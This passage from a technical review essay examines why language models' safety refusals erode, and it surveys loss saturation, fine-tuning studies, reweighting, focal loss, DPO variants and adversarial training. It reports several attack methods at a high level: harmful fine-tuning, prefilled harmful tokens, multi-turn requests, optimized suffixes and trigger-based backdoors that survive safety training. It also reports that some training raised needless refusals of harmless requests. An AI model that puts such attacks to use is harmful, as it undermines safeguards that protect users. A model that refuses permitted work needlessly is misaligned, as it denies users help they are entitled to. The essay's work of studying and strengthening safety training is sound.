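|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 103 | 5.6 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 10,000 | 10.2 |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 100,000 | 12.5 |

A hundred times as much safety training less than doubles the time an attacker needs. With a loss that saturates later, developers could build large margins with less training, but the time an attacker needs would still rise only in proportion to the margin. Under the same assumptions, this asymmetry holds for any behavior, safety-related or not, that a developer trains with cross-entropy and an attacker reverses with it.

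Ordinary fine-tuning is a better test of whether margins are small because its data doesn't directly reward compliance with harmful requests. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%.

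*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets on two small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses to AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the scores after training that updated all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
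| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by their gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 |

Training on a hundred mathematics problems damaged the Qwen model's refusals nearly as much as training on openly harmful answers, but did little damage to the Llama model's. The damage also depends on the training method. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, the same problems left Llama at 1.10, no worse than before. Harmless training erodes refusals much more easily in some models than in others, and any explanation based only on the shape of the loss has to account for that difference.

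### Does curvature explain the erosion?

Springer and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the loss curves as the weights change. They assume that safety depends mostly on a few sensitive directions in the space of weights. Near the aligned model, the damage from a small change in the weights grows with the square of its size along those directions. They also assume that the gradient g of the new task initially points away from the sensitive directions, so fine-tuning seems safe. After a short time t, however, the weights have moved by

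−t·g + (t²/2)·H·g,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the new task's loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not, because the gradient turns as training proceeds. The movement along the sensitive directions then grows as t², and the damage as its square, t⁴. Twice as much training does sixteen times as much damage, as long as t is small enough for the approximation to hold.

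The theorem assumes that the gradient turns in this way, and the experiments leave open whether it does. Springer and colleagues confirmed that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions and computed how far each fine-tuned model had moved along them. When all the weights were trained, this overlap was larger for the more damaging datasets, except for the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness. Because the overlap describes only where a model ended up, it cannot distinguish a gradient that gradually turned from one that pointed along those directions from the start. Measuring the turn would require second derivatives, which Springer and colleagues call computationally prohibitive.

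Curvature and margins are also connected, although Springer and colleagues do not present their account as one about saturation. They use the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions. If a model refuses with probability p and otherwise complies, the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the margin. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at 60% refusal, 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%, so a refusal looks sharply curved when its margin is small and flat when it is saturated. Springer and colleagues measured curvature over the full text of safe answers, so some of what they found may reflect uncertainty about wording rather than about whether to refuse.

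A behavior with a large margin can also fail suddenly even when the margin shrinks steadily. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a margin from 10 to −2 at a constant rate. The failure rate stays below 1% until the margin reaches 5, then climbs to 88% as the margin falls to −2. A developer who tracked only refusals would see almost no change at first, then a rapid drop.

Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Performance stayed almost constant up to some amount of noise and then fell quickly. In Llama and Qwen, safety tolerated as much noise as basic language ability, and more than coding did. In Mistral, safety failed considerably earlier than basic ability. If safety training generally left refusals with unusually small margins, safety should have been among the first abilities to fail in all three models. But the safety test was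 AdvBench, which contains familiar requests, so the result doesn't cover rare ones.

Changes in the worst direction, found by optimization, destroyed every ability almost at once, so weakness in that direction doesn't show that safety is unusually fragile. Fine-tuning fell between random noise and this worst case. Changes toward an official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B had much the same effect as random noise, while changes toward a version trained on Alpaca did damage sooner. Along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, the model soon lost all its abilities and gave empty phrases of agreement. A test that only checks for refusals would count those phrases as harmful.

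A behavior with a small gradient can be durable. In August 2026, an outsider to the field trained a toy transformer on an ordinary skill and a refusal behavior, then on an unrelated task. At the start of the new training, the gradient was about 0.0002 for the refusal and 0.06 for the skill. The skill fell below 90% accuracy within 20 steps, while the refusal lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps in the experiment's only three runs, each with a different random seed. The refusal's margin began near 10 and shrank smoothly in every run, despite the wide variation in when it failed. The two behaviors may have differed in other ways, such as how many weights they shared with the new task. Still, the result is consistent with the logistic loss, in which a small gradient on a correct answer indicates a large margin.

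### Rare behaviors that last

A rare behavior can still be robust. When researchers train a model to behave differently if a chosen trigger appears in the prompt, that behavior can survive later safety training even if the trigger is rare. The identity in *Conditional misalignment*, discussed above, was similarly tied to a training prompt, so tests without that prompt did not reveal it.

Unwanted behavior that appears only with a trigger lasts through safety training because the training examples don't include the trigger. The model already behaves well on those examples, so the loss is low and the gradient is small. This saturation helps preserve the triggered behavior, which training can change only through shared weights.

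The trigger also differs from a rare kind of harmful request in variety, which frequency does not measure. A fixed trigger is a single distinctive feature for the model to learn, and every example containing it has the same response. Unusual harmful requests take many forms, so a few examples may have little in common with the next one a user writes. The variety of training examples could therefore matter more than their number.

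### Requests that the training data did not cover

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with added safety training. Both responded safely 100% of the time when a long document stated the harmful request outright, but they were less reliable when the request took a less familiar form and they had to piece it together from fragments. A larger margin on the direct request may not help with fragments, because the request never appears as a single piece of text. Either a lack of such examples in the training data or a reliance on alarming words could explain this failure.

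Wording can also weaken the internal signal of harm. Kwon's classifier, trained on AdvBench, gave requests like those in AdvBench an average score of 0.97, but gave unsafe requests with different wording only 0.49. Harmless requests that sounded alarming scored 0.21. Training the classifier on more varied harmful requests helped it catch more of them, but it also flagged 64% of the alarming-sounding harmless requests, up from 12%. These errors may come from the classifier rather than the model. In a separate test, the model's refusals depended more on actual harm than on alarming words, which is evidence against the idea that it had learned only a superficial cue.

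*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* attributes safety failures in languages that are scarce in training data to the step from recognizing harm to refusing. If so, safety training in common languages may teach the model to recognize harmful requests in more languages than it teaches the model to refuse them in.

The number of new examples needed to repair a failure is informative, because a shortage of data is easy to fix if the loss still produces large gradients on the missing cases. Lyu and colleagues compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. All three used cross-entropy and safety data from Qi and colleagues, whose published set has only 256 harmful requests. The first used ordinary refusals, the second supplied 50 tokens of a harmful answer before each refusal, and the third placed the 50 harmful tokens partway through a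 refusal and trained the model to refuse again. The table gives the ASR for attacks with 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Further training | Harmful text at the start (25, 100 tokens) | Harmful text inside a refusal (25, 100 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3%, 84.3% | 76.6%, 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8%, 20.9% | 18.4%, 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text inside a refusal | 6.5%, 21.2% | 2.7%, 5.9% |

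More training on ordinary refusals left both weaknesses in place, while a few hundred examples in the right context largely removed them. The loss saturates the same way in all three rows, so its shape cannot explain the difference. Training with harmful openings helped less against harmful text inside a refusal and against openings longer than those in the training data. The last method handled both attacks, but for each example it also chose the insertion point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of coverage.

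The top row also shows that a refusal already under way offers little protection. The ASR was about the same whether the harmful text came at the start or in the middle of a refusal. A model can therefore favor the right opening words by a large margin and still fail later in the same response.

Refusals are harder to repair in conversations, where an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. *ShallowDefend* found that Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to such attacks 59.9% of the time on average, but only 38.0% when the attacks were human-written. Qwen3-8B averaged 46.1%. SFT on safe replies in such conversations raised the averages to 75.9% for Llama and 59.9% for Qwen. The lack of such training data therefore accounted for part of the weakness, but both models still failed often after the SFT.

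The best versions, which used reinforcement learning and an explicit decision before each reply, did much better on the same conversations, averaging 92.9% for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen. The training also made Llama refuse more harmless requests, raising the rate on one test from 10.0% to 21.6%. The improvement also varied between attacks that were absent from the training data. In the version of Llama rewarded only for the decision, safe responses rose from 59.8% to 96.6% on one set of these attacks, but only from 38.0% to 58.5% on the human-written ones.

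We can't attribute these gains to a loss that saturates later, because the training also changed the response format and used the model's own samples. Comparing SFT and DPO on the same conversations comes closer to testing the loss, but the result depended on the model. SFT did better in Llama (75.9% against 69.4%), and DPO did better in Qwen (80.2% against 59.9%).

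## Trials of reweighting: importance weights, focal loss and per-category margins

If a loss that shrinks during training leaves rare behaviors with small margins, giving more weight to rare or difficult examples should help. Reweighting also tests the saturation hypothesis more cleanly than most remedies, because it changes how strongly each example affects the model without changing the examples themselves. Researchers tried it first on image and text classifiers, and later in preference training for chat models.

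### Class weights that wear off

An importance weight multiplies an example's loss by a fixed factor. If a kind of request makes up 1% of the training data but should count for 10%, each example of it has a classical weight of 10.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights favoring either class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures a network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer clearly depended on the weights. Changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did. On a typical test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their starting point.

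This fits the earlier point that a weight of 256 is equivalent to copying each picture 256 times, which does not change the maximum-margin solution. The weight adds only 5.5, the natural logarithm of 256, to the margin, which is large compared with a margin of 2 but small compared with a margin of 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* later gave a formal theory of the effect along these lines.

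When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training images from one class, the networks developed a lasting bias toward the other class, and weights chosen to offset the imbalance did not correct it. Removing distinct images can move the maximum-margin solution because they lie at different points, whereas weighting an image acts like adding copies at the same point. For refusals, this suggests that adding a new kind of harmful request to the training data helps more than putting extra weight on one already there.

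However, the effect of the weights took a long time to fade. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the training data, but the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took more than 100 passes to settle. Safety fine-tuning is also short, so extra weight on rare refusals should still have much of its effect when training ends.

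Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect of the class weights even in long runs, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton suggest that weight decay works because it stops the parameters from growing so large that only the examples nearest the boundary matter. They find this fix awkward because the effect of a class weight then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

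### Training for the worst group

In group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the developer sorts the training data into groups, and the algorithm minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. It keeps a weight for each group and raises that weight during training when the group's loss is high.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on three tasks with misleading cues. The first was the CelebA hair-color task, in which blond men are rare. In the second, Waterbirds, a network tells waterbirds from land birds. Most of the birds appear against a matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the third, MultiNLI, BERT decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as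 "never" usually indicate a contradiction. The rarest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of about 206,000, that contain such a word even though the second sentence follows from the first.

The table gives accuracy on new examples of the worst group, first for training on the average loss and then for group DRO.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the model fits the data | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
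| Strong weight decay | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

In the top row, every model classified at least 99% of its training examples correctly, even in the rarest group. The loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had little loss to reduce, although it still gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The models failed on the rare groups only when the examples were new. Like the linear classifier in Puli and colleagues' experiment, they had probably memorized the exceptions, so a good margin on a rare training example was little evidence that they would classify a new one correctly.

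Strong weight decay and early stopping both kept the training loss well above zero. When models were trained on the average loss, this greatly lowered accuracy on the worst group in the image tasks, because a model that cannot fit everything reduces the average loss most by fitting the common groups. Group DRO made the models fit the rare groups too, and the regularization made that fit carry over to new examples. On MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but early stopping did.

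These results partly fit the saturation hypothesis, since reweighting worked best when the loss had not faded. But weight decay and early stopping also limit memorization, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of keeping the loss from fading.

One addition to the method provides better evidence that larger margins help. Small groups tend to have a bigger gap between training and test performance, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss when choosing which group to favor, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land, so the algorithm keeps favoring them until their actual loss is lower than that of the larger groups. The addition raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

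Fixed weights were less reliable than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues also sampled every group equally often, which is equivalent to weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency. They tuned weight decay and stopping time for each method. Equal sampling came within 6 points of group DRO on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, the only language task, it reached 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% with no weighting. The researchers think equal sampling overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others.

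To use group DRO for refusals, a developer would need to sort harmful requests into groups before training. A kind of request the developer never thought of would have no group, so the method could not give it any weight.

### Keeping the weights effective

Wang and colleagues, whose theory of polynomial-tailed losses appeared earlier, blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy for the failure of importance weights. Their loss has an ordinary shape, such as the logistic curve, up to a chosen margin β. Above β, the loss at margin m is

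1/(m − β + 1)^α,

where α sets how fast it falls. They prove where a linear classifier ends up if the data is separable and training continues indefinitely. Among all parameter settings of length 1 that classify every example correctly, training approaches the one that minimizes

Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α,

where wᵢ is the weight of example i and mᵢ is its margin. The sum contains the weights, so they continue to matter however long training lasts.

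For example, suppose a common and a rare behavior have separate parameters and α is 1. Minimizing the sum makes each margin proportional to the cube root of its weight. A weight of 8 on the rare behavior gives it twice the margin of the common one, and a weight of 1,000 gives it ten times.

Wang and colleagues tested the loss on image classifiers that they trained well past perfect training accuracy. One task had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had only 33 pictures. Importance weights had little effect with cross-entropy. With the polynomial tail, the weights helped on both tasks, and test accuracy was up to 9 percentage points higher than with reweighted cross-entropy. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, as the theory predicts.

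This comparison changes the loss and holds the data fixed, so it is direct evidence that an exponential tail can hurt a rare class. But a slower tail was not enough by itself, because it helped by letting the importance weights keep their effect. In a simulation with two clusters of points, the unweighted polynomial loss had a large test error, as did the maximum-margin classifier.

The advantage also shrank when Wang and colleagues stopped training at the best validation score, which improved results with both losses. The polynomial loss remained clearly better on cats and dogs, but the difference on CelebA was small. Fine-tuning a language model for one or two passes is more like these shorter runs, so changing the loss's tail would probably gain less than 9 points there. Discarding common examples until the classes were balanced, then training with ordinary cross-entropy, also competed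 strongly.

### Focal loss

Focal loss gives more weight to hard examples, whatever group they belong to. Lin, Goyal and colleagues designed it for networks that find objects in pictures (*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, 2017). Such a network may check about 100,000 locations in each picture, nearly all of them easily recognized background. The small losses from these easy locations can add up to more than the losses from the few difficult ones.

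If p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p.

With γ = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger γ reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right. To find the gradient weight, let p = σ(m), where m is the margin, so that p rises with m at the rate p(1 − p). The logarithm and the factor in front of it both change with p, so the product rule gives two terms:

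gradient weight = (1 − p)^γ · [(1 − p) + γ·p·ln(1/p)].

For γ = 2 and p = 0.6, the factor in front is 0.16 and the bracket is 1.01, so the weight is 0.16. For p = 0.99, the factor is 0.0001 and the bracket is 0.03, so the weight is 0.000003.

| Probability of the right answer | Cross-entropy weight | Focal loss weight, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.000003 |

The example at 60% has 40 times the gradient weight of the one at 99% under cross-entropy, and about 54,000 times under focal loss. But focal loss lowers both weights, and the weight at 99% falls by a factor of more than 3,000. Focal loss shifts relative emphasis toward hard examples by making the loss saturate sooner on learned ones. Near certainty, its weight is about 3(1 − p)³, so each additional unit of margin divides the weight by about 20, compared with 2.7 for cross-entropy.

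In object detection this shift is useful. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 99% at 100,000 easy locations in a picture and 60% at 100 hard ones. Under cross-entropy, the total weight of the easy locations is 1,000 and that of the hard ones is 40. Focal loss reduces these totals to 0.3 and 16, so the hard locations now have most of the weight. On COCO, a standard set of photographs, cross-entropy with the best class weights scored 31.1 points of average precision, and focal loss with γ = 2 scored 34.0. Raising γ to 5 reduced the score to 32.2.

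Even in this task, focal loss favored hard examples more than rare ones. The best setting weighted objects, the rare class, three times as heavily as background with cross-entropy, but only a third as heavily with focal loss at γ = 2. In a trained network, raising γ hardly changed how the loss was spread among objects, but it concentrated nearly all the background loss on a few difficult locations.

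The simple model of a common and a rare behavior from the theory of losses shows what focal loss would do if the two behaviors shared no parameters. The table compares the two losses at time 10,000, with the same learning rate and the rare behavior making up 1% of the data.

| Loss | Common behavior: margin, failure rate | Rare behavior: margin, failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.2, 0.01% | 4.6, 1% |
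| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 3.8, 2.3% | 2.1, 11% |

Focal loss narrows the gap between the behaviors but leaves both much less reliable. Training the rare behavior to 99% would take about 1,100 times as long as with cross-entropy. A higher learning rate could offset only a small part of this slowdown.

Small margins are enough for object detection because average precision depends on the order of the scores, and a network can rank objects above background without being certain of either. A language model needs to be nearly certain to refuse a dangerous request, because users can ask many times. Focal loss might still help if easy refusals were outweighing hard ones that use the same parameters in training, but it would be a poor way to build large margins.

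### Pairs that DPO leaves in the wrong order

DPO already gives the most weight to pairs whose margin is negative. Even so, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that when a model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, DPO seldom reverses that ranking. Most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

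They then trained three language models with DPO on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. When Pythia-2.8B reached its lowest loss on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from widening the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

The reason lies partly in DPO's use of a reference model. Let c be the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the rejected and the preferred response. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on it is at most

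ln(1 + e^(−βc)),

which is the same as a DPO margin of at least βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the margin must reach 1, where the gradient weight is still 0.27. With c = 60, as in the earlier example of a model that strongly favors the harmful answer, the margin must reach 6. The gradient weight has fallen to 0.0025 by then, so DPO nearly stops pushing before the ranking changes.

Here the loss saturates while the model still prefers the wrong response, but saturation may not be what limited the experiment. Further training corrected more pairs, but only long after the held-out loss had begun to rise. A stronger training signal on the misranked pairs might therefore have made the model memorize them sooner. Chen and colleagues also observed that the hard-to-learn pairs tended to be longer and that the easy ones had less ambiguous labels.

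Ranking accuracy is also a poor measure of refusal. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a short refusal can be more probable than one particular long harmful answer even when the model usually complies. Chen and colleagues, who do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, found that it rose with win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response) only while the model was close to its reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

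### Emphasizing the pairs a model already gets right

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, concluded from Chen and colleagues' result that DPO training on pairs it cannot correct is wasted. Their method reverses focal loss by multiplying the DPO loss by p^γ, where p is the probability that the DPO margin implies for the preferred response. Badly misranked pairs therefore count for less.

The FocalPO paper tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, FocalPO won 54.7% of comparisons, against 48.2% for DPO. Without the correction, the win rates were 49.8% and 47.5%, a difference that could be chance. The gains for a Mistral model were smaller, at 22.5% against 20.6% with the correction. In a separate comparison, a version that used the original focal factor (1 − p)^γ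 to stress misranked pairs did worse than plain DPO.

The gradient weights suggest that this may not be evidence against giving hard examples more weight. FocalPO's gradient weight is p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ·ln p), and the table gives its values for the settings Liu and colleagues used.

| DPO margin | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | Version stressing misranked pairs, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
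| −2 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.00009 |

FocalPO barely changes the push on correctly ranked pairs. It reduces the push on badly misranked pairs, although moderately misranked pairs still have the largest weight. The version that stresses misranked pairs raises their weight only slightly, but it pushes about four times less on correctly ranked pairs at a margin of 2 and 75 times less at a margin of 5. Its poor result may therefore mean that saturating sooner is harmful. None of the three losses keeps pushing on correctly ranked pairs for longer than DPO does, so the experiment does not test that remedy.

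"Misranked" also means something different in FocalPO. Chen and colleagues compare the probabilities of the two responses, whereas FocalPO uses the DPO margin, which starts at zero even for pairs that the model misranks by Chen and colleagues' measure. The margin becomes negative only if training moves the model in the wrong direction on that pair, for example because its label conflicts with the labels of similar pairs.

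Mislabeled pairs are a good reason to limit the weight of hard examples. *CompassDPO* (2026) applies this idea to safety training by using the DPO margin to control how much unreliable comparisons affect each batch. But a correctly labeled refusal of an unusual request can also have a large loss, because it is rare and conflicts with the model's tendency to be helpful. Reducing its weight might improve ordinary chat while leaving that refusal weak, and AlpacaEval would not detect the problem because it measures chat quality, not safety.

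Another approach is to change when the model sees difficult pairs. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sort safety pairs by difficulty and train on harder ones as the model improves. Their method matched the baseline's safety with 75% of the data. It also updates the reference model during training, which could account for some of the gain. Each update resets every DPO margin to zero, so pairs that had nearly stopped influencing training influence it again.

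### A separate margin for each kind of harm

A safety margin, like the offset that Amini and colleagues introduced, delays saturation on the pairs where it applies. Focal loss hastens saturation on examples the model has already learned. The two remedies should therefore affect the final margin differently, even though both favor examples the model has not yet learned.

*SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, uses one such margin for all kinds of harm. It first reorders the training pairs so that a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. *BSO* (2026) explains that the margin then applies only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and criticizes it as a heuristic that does not follow from the training objective. Kim and colleagues report that the model reached almost 100% safety but became more conservative.

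A single margin applies the same requirement to kinds of harm that the model reliably refuses and kinds it often gets wrong. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, argue that this produces models that are safe on average but weak on a minority of harm categories. Cat-DPO gives each category its own margin, which becomes stricter while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and looser once it improves. In tests on two models, Cat-DPO improved average helpfulness and harmlessness compared with six other preference methods, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories.

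Of these methods, Cat-DPO comes closest to a remedy for saturation on rare behaviors. Like group DRO, it responds to the model's performance on each group, and it sets a stricter margin for weak categories without reducing the weight on those the model has already learned. Better results in the weakest categories would fit the claim that ordinary DPO stops learning from them too soon. However, a category can be weak for reasons other than rarity, such as poor labels or requests that are hard to recognize, and a stricter margin may help in those cases too.

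The method also depends on detecting failures. If a developer checks 100 responses in a category and all are safe, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Relaxing the margin at that point would leave the category only moderately reliable. A category's average can also hide failures on rare wordings, just as an average over all harms can hide failures in a rare category.

### Balancing the two responses in a pair

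In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight the two responses within each pair separately. They argue that DPO overfits whichever response the model understands better, and they measure understanding by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Balanced DPO gives less weight to the better-understood response and more to the other. If the preferred response's understanding score is twice the rejected response's, the standard setting multiplies the preferred response's log-ratio by 0.52 and the rejected response's by 1.48.

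The table gives the share of safe responses on two tests. StrongReject consists of direct requests for harmful help. The suffix attack adds text found by running an optimization procedure on another model.

| Training | Qwen2-7B: direct, suffix | Mistral-7B: direct, suffix | Vicuna-7B: direct, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5%, 97.4% | 47.1%, 77.0% | 67.5%, 75.4% |
| DPO | 84.0%, 93.5% | 70.3%, 65.3% | 78.9%, 90.5% |
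| SafeDPO | 86.5%, 90.9% | 72.2%, 46.7% | 80.5%, 79.2% |
| Balanced DPO | 92.0%, 98.6% | 73.5%, 81.8% | 85.6%, 90.9% |

DPO and SafeDPO made Mistral safer on direct requests but more vulnerable to the suffix attack. Balanced DPO made it safer against both. The attack results came from only 25 AdvBench requests over 50 rounds, so they are weak evidence about other requests. Still, direct tests clearly can miss a loss of robustness.

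Balanced DPO changes only how the gradient is divided between raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. Weighting the two unequally would also change the gradient's overall strength, so Zhao and colleagues add a factor that cancels this change. For any given DPO margin, the overall gradient weight is then exactly the same as in plain DPO, so the method's gain does not come from delaying saturation.

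In Qwen2-7B, the response weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.0% to 85.3%, and the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6%. Using both raised it to 92.0%. The separate gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the combined gain probably is not.

Zhao and colleagues also split the training pairs into a more balanced and a less balanced half, and ran plain DPO on each. The less balanced half produced larger DPO margins in training, but the resulting Mistral model was less safe, by 1.3 points on StrongReject and 4 points on another test. These differences are small, but like the results with easily distinguished pairs in *More is Less*, they suggest that a large margin on the training pairs does not ensure safe responses to new requests.

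### What the extra weight costs

Suppose safety examples make up 1% of the data and a developer gives each a weight of 100. The safety examples then carry about half of the total weight in training. In the simple logistic model with separate parameters, this adds 3.9 to the rare behavior's margin and subtracts only 0.7 from the common one's. Extra weight should therefore do little harm to the common behavior unless the two share features, as refusing and helping do. A feature that makes the model refuse a harmful question about medicines may also occur in a patient's ordinary question.

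The measured side effects vary. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. DPO on safety data reduced Mistral's score on a general test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 94.6% to 88.7%, while Balanced DPO reduced it to 90.5%. Neither method changed Mistral's school mathematics score by more than a point. Zhao and colleagues did not report how often their models refused harmless requests. They used XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, but scored responses only to the harmful ones.

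*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts to limit needless refusals. The reward prioritizes safety on harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, it is the lowest of several scores, including safety and usefulness, so a needless refusal earns little however safe it is. The penalty for drifting from the starting model also applies only to harmless prompts. In ordinary RLHF, that penalty limits how large the refusal margin can grow, as in the three-token example above. Removing it from harmful prompts lifts that limit, while keeping it on harmless ones discourages the model from refusing those too.

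## Trials of hard-example mining and adversarial training

Reweighting can make an example count for more, but it can't help with requests that are missing from the training data. Hard-example mining keeps the same loss and changes which examples the model trains on. A hard example is one that the model still gets wrong, or only narrowly gets right, so its gradient weight is large. If developers keep supplying such examples, even a loss that saturates early keeps producing large updates. When someone builds the examples to make the model fail, the method is called adversarial training.

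### The mining loop

In hard-example mining, a developer trains a model, searches for inputs on which it fails, adds them to the training data with the right answers, and trains again. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace this loop to face detectors of the mid-1990s, whose developers kept adding background patches that the detectors had mistaken for faces. For support vector machines, a version of the loop provably reaches the same solution as training on the whole dataset, because the hinge loss is zero for examples correctly classified beyond the target margin.

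Pausing to search for failures would make training a deep network too slow, so Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each training step. Their network computes the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images, drops near-duplicates, and trains on only the 128 regions with the highest loss. Average precision rose from 67.2 to 69.9 points on VOC 2007 and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the harder COCO set.

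They also tested whether mining was necessary, since easy regions have a small loss and a small gradient, and a network that trains on all regions should therefore learn mostly from the hard ones anyway. With 2,048 regions per step and a retuned learning rate, the network scored 68.7 points, achieving a little over half of the gain from mining. A smaller network scored 59.6 with ordinary sampling, 60.4 with the large batches and 62.0 with mining. Saturation does shift training toward hard examples, as the theory predicts, but explicit selection shifted it further.

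### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 examples

Suppose a model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in its training data 99.9% of the time, but refuses one in every 10,000 only 10% of the time. The gradient weights for the two groups are 0.001 and 0.9. The table compares random batches of 64 with batches of the 64 highest-loss examples from a pool of 10,000.

| | Random batch | Mined batch |
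|---|---|---|
| Examples scored per step | 64 | 10,000 |
| Steps that include a failure | 0.64% | 63% |
| Average number of failures per step | 0.0064 | 1 |
| Failures' share of the total gradient weight | 8% | 93% |

Random batches include a failure about once every 157 steps. Mining raises the average gradient from failures per step by a factor of 156, the size of the pool divided by the size of the batch. For a fixed number of steps, this is like giving each failure an importance weight of 156, which can raise its margin by up to about 5 under the logistic loss. Unlike a fixed weight, the increase ends once the example is no longer among the hardest.

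Mining's advantage is much smaller for a fixed amount of computation. Over one pass through the data, each failure enters one batch under either method. Training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so mining a pool of 10,000 examples takes about a third as much as training on all of them. When the failures are already in the dataset, mining mostly saves computation. It can do more when it finds inputs that nobody had collected.

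### A classifier that people tried to break

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used human adversaries for that search. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier of about 300 million parameters to read a short story excerpt and reject any next sentence in which a character is injured. They counted every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophic failure.

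The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote examples by hand, which added 1,492 to the training data. The researchers then used GPT-3 to paraphrase the handwritten examples, and they added the 12,514 paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added another 4,904. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so any gain came from the kind of example, not the amount of data.

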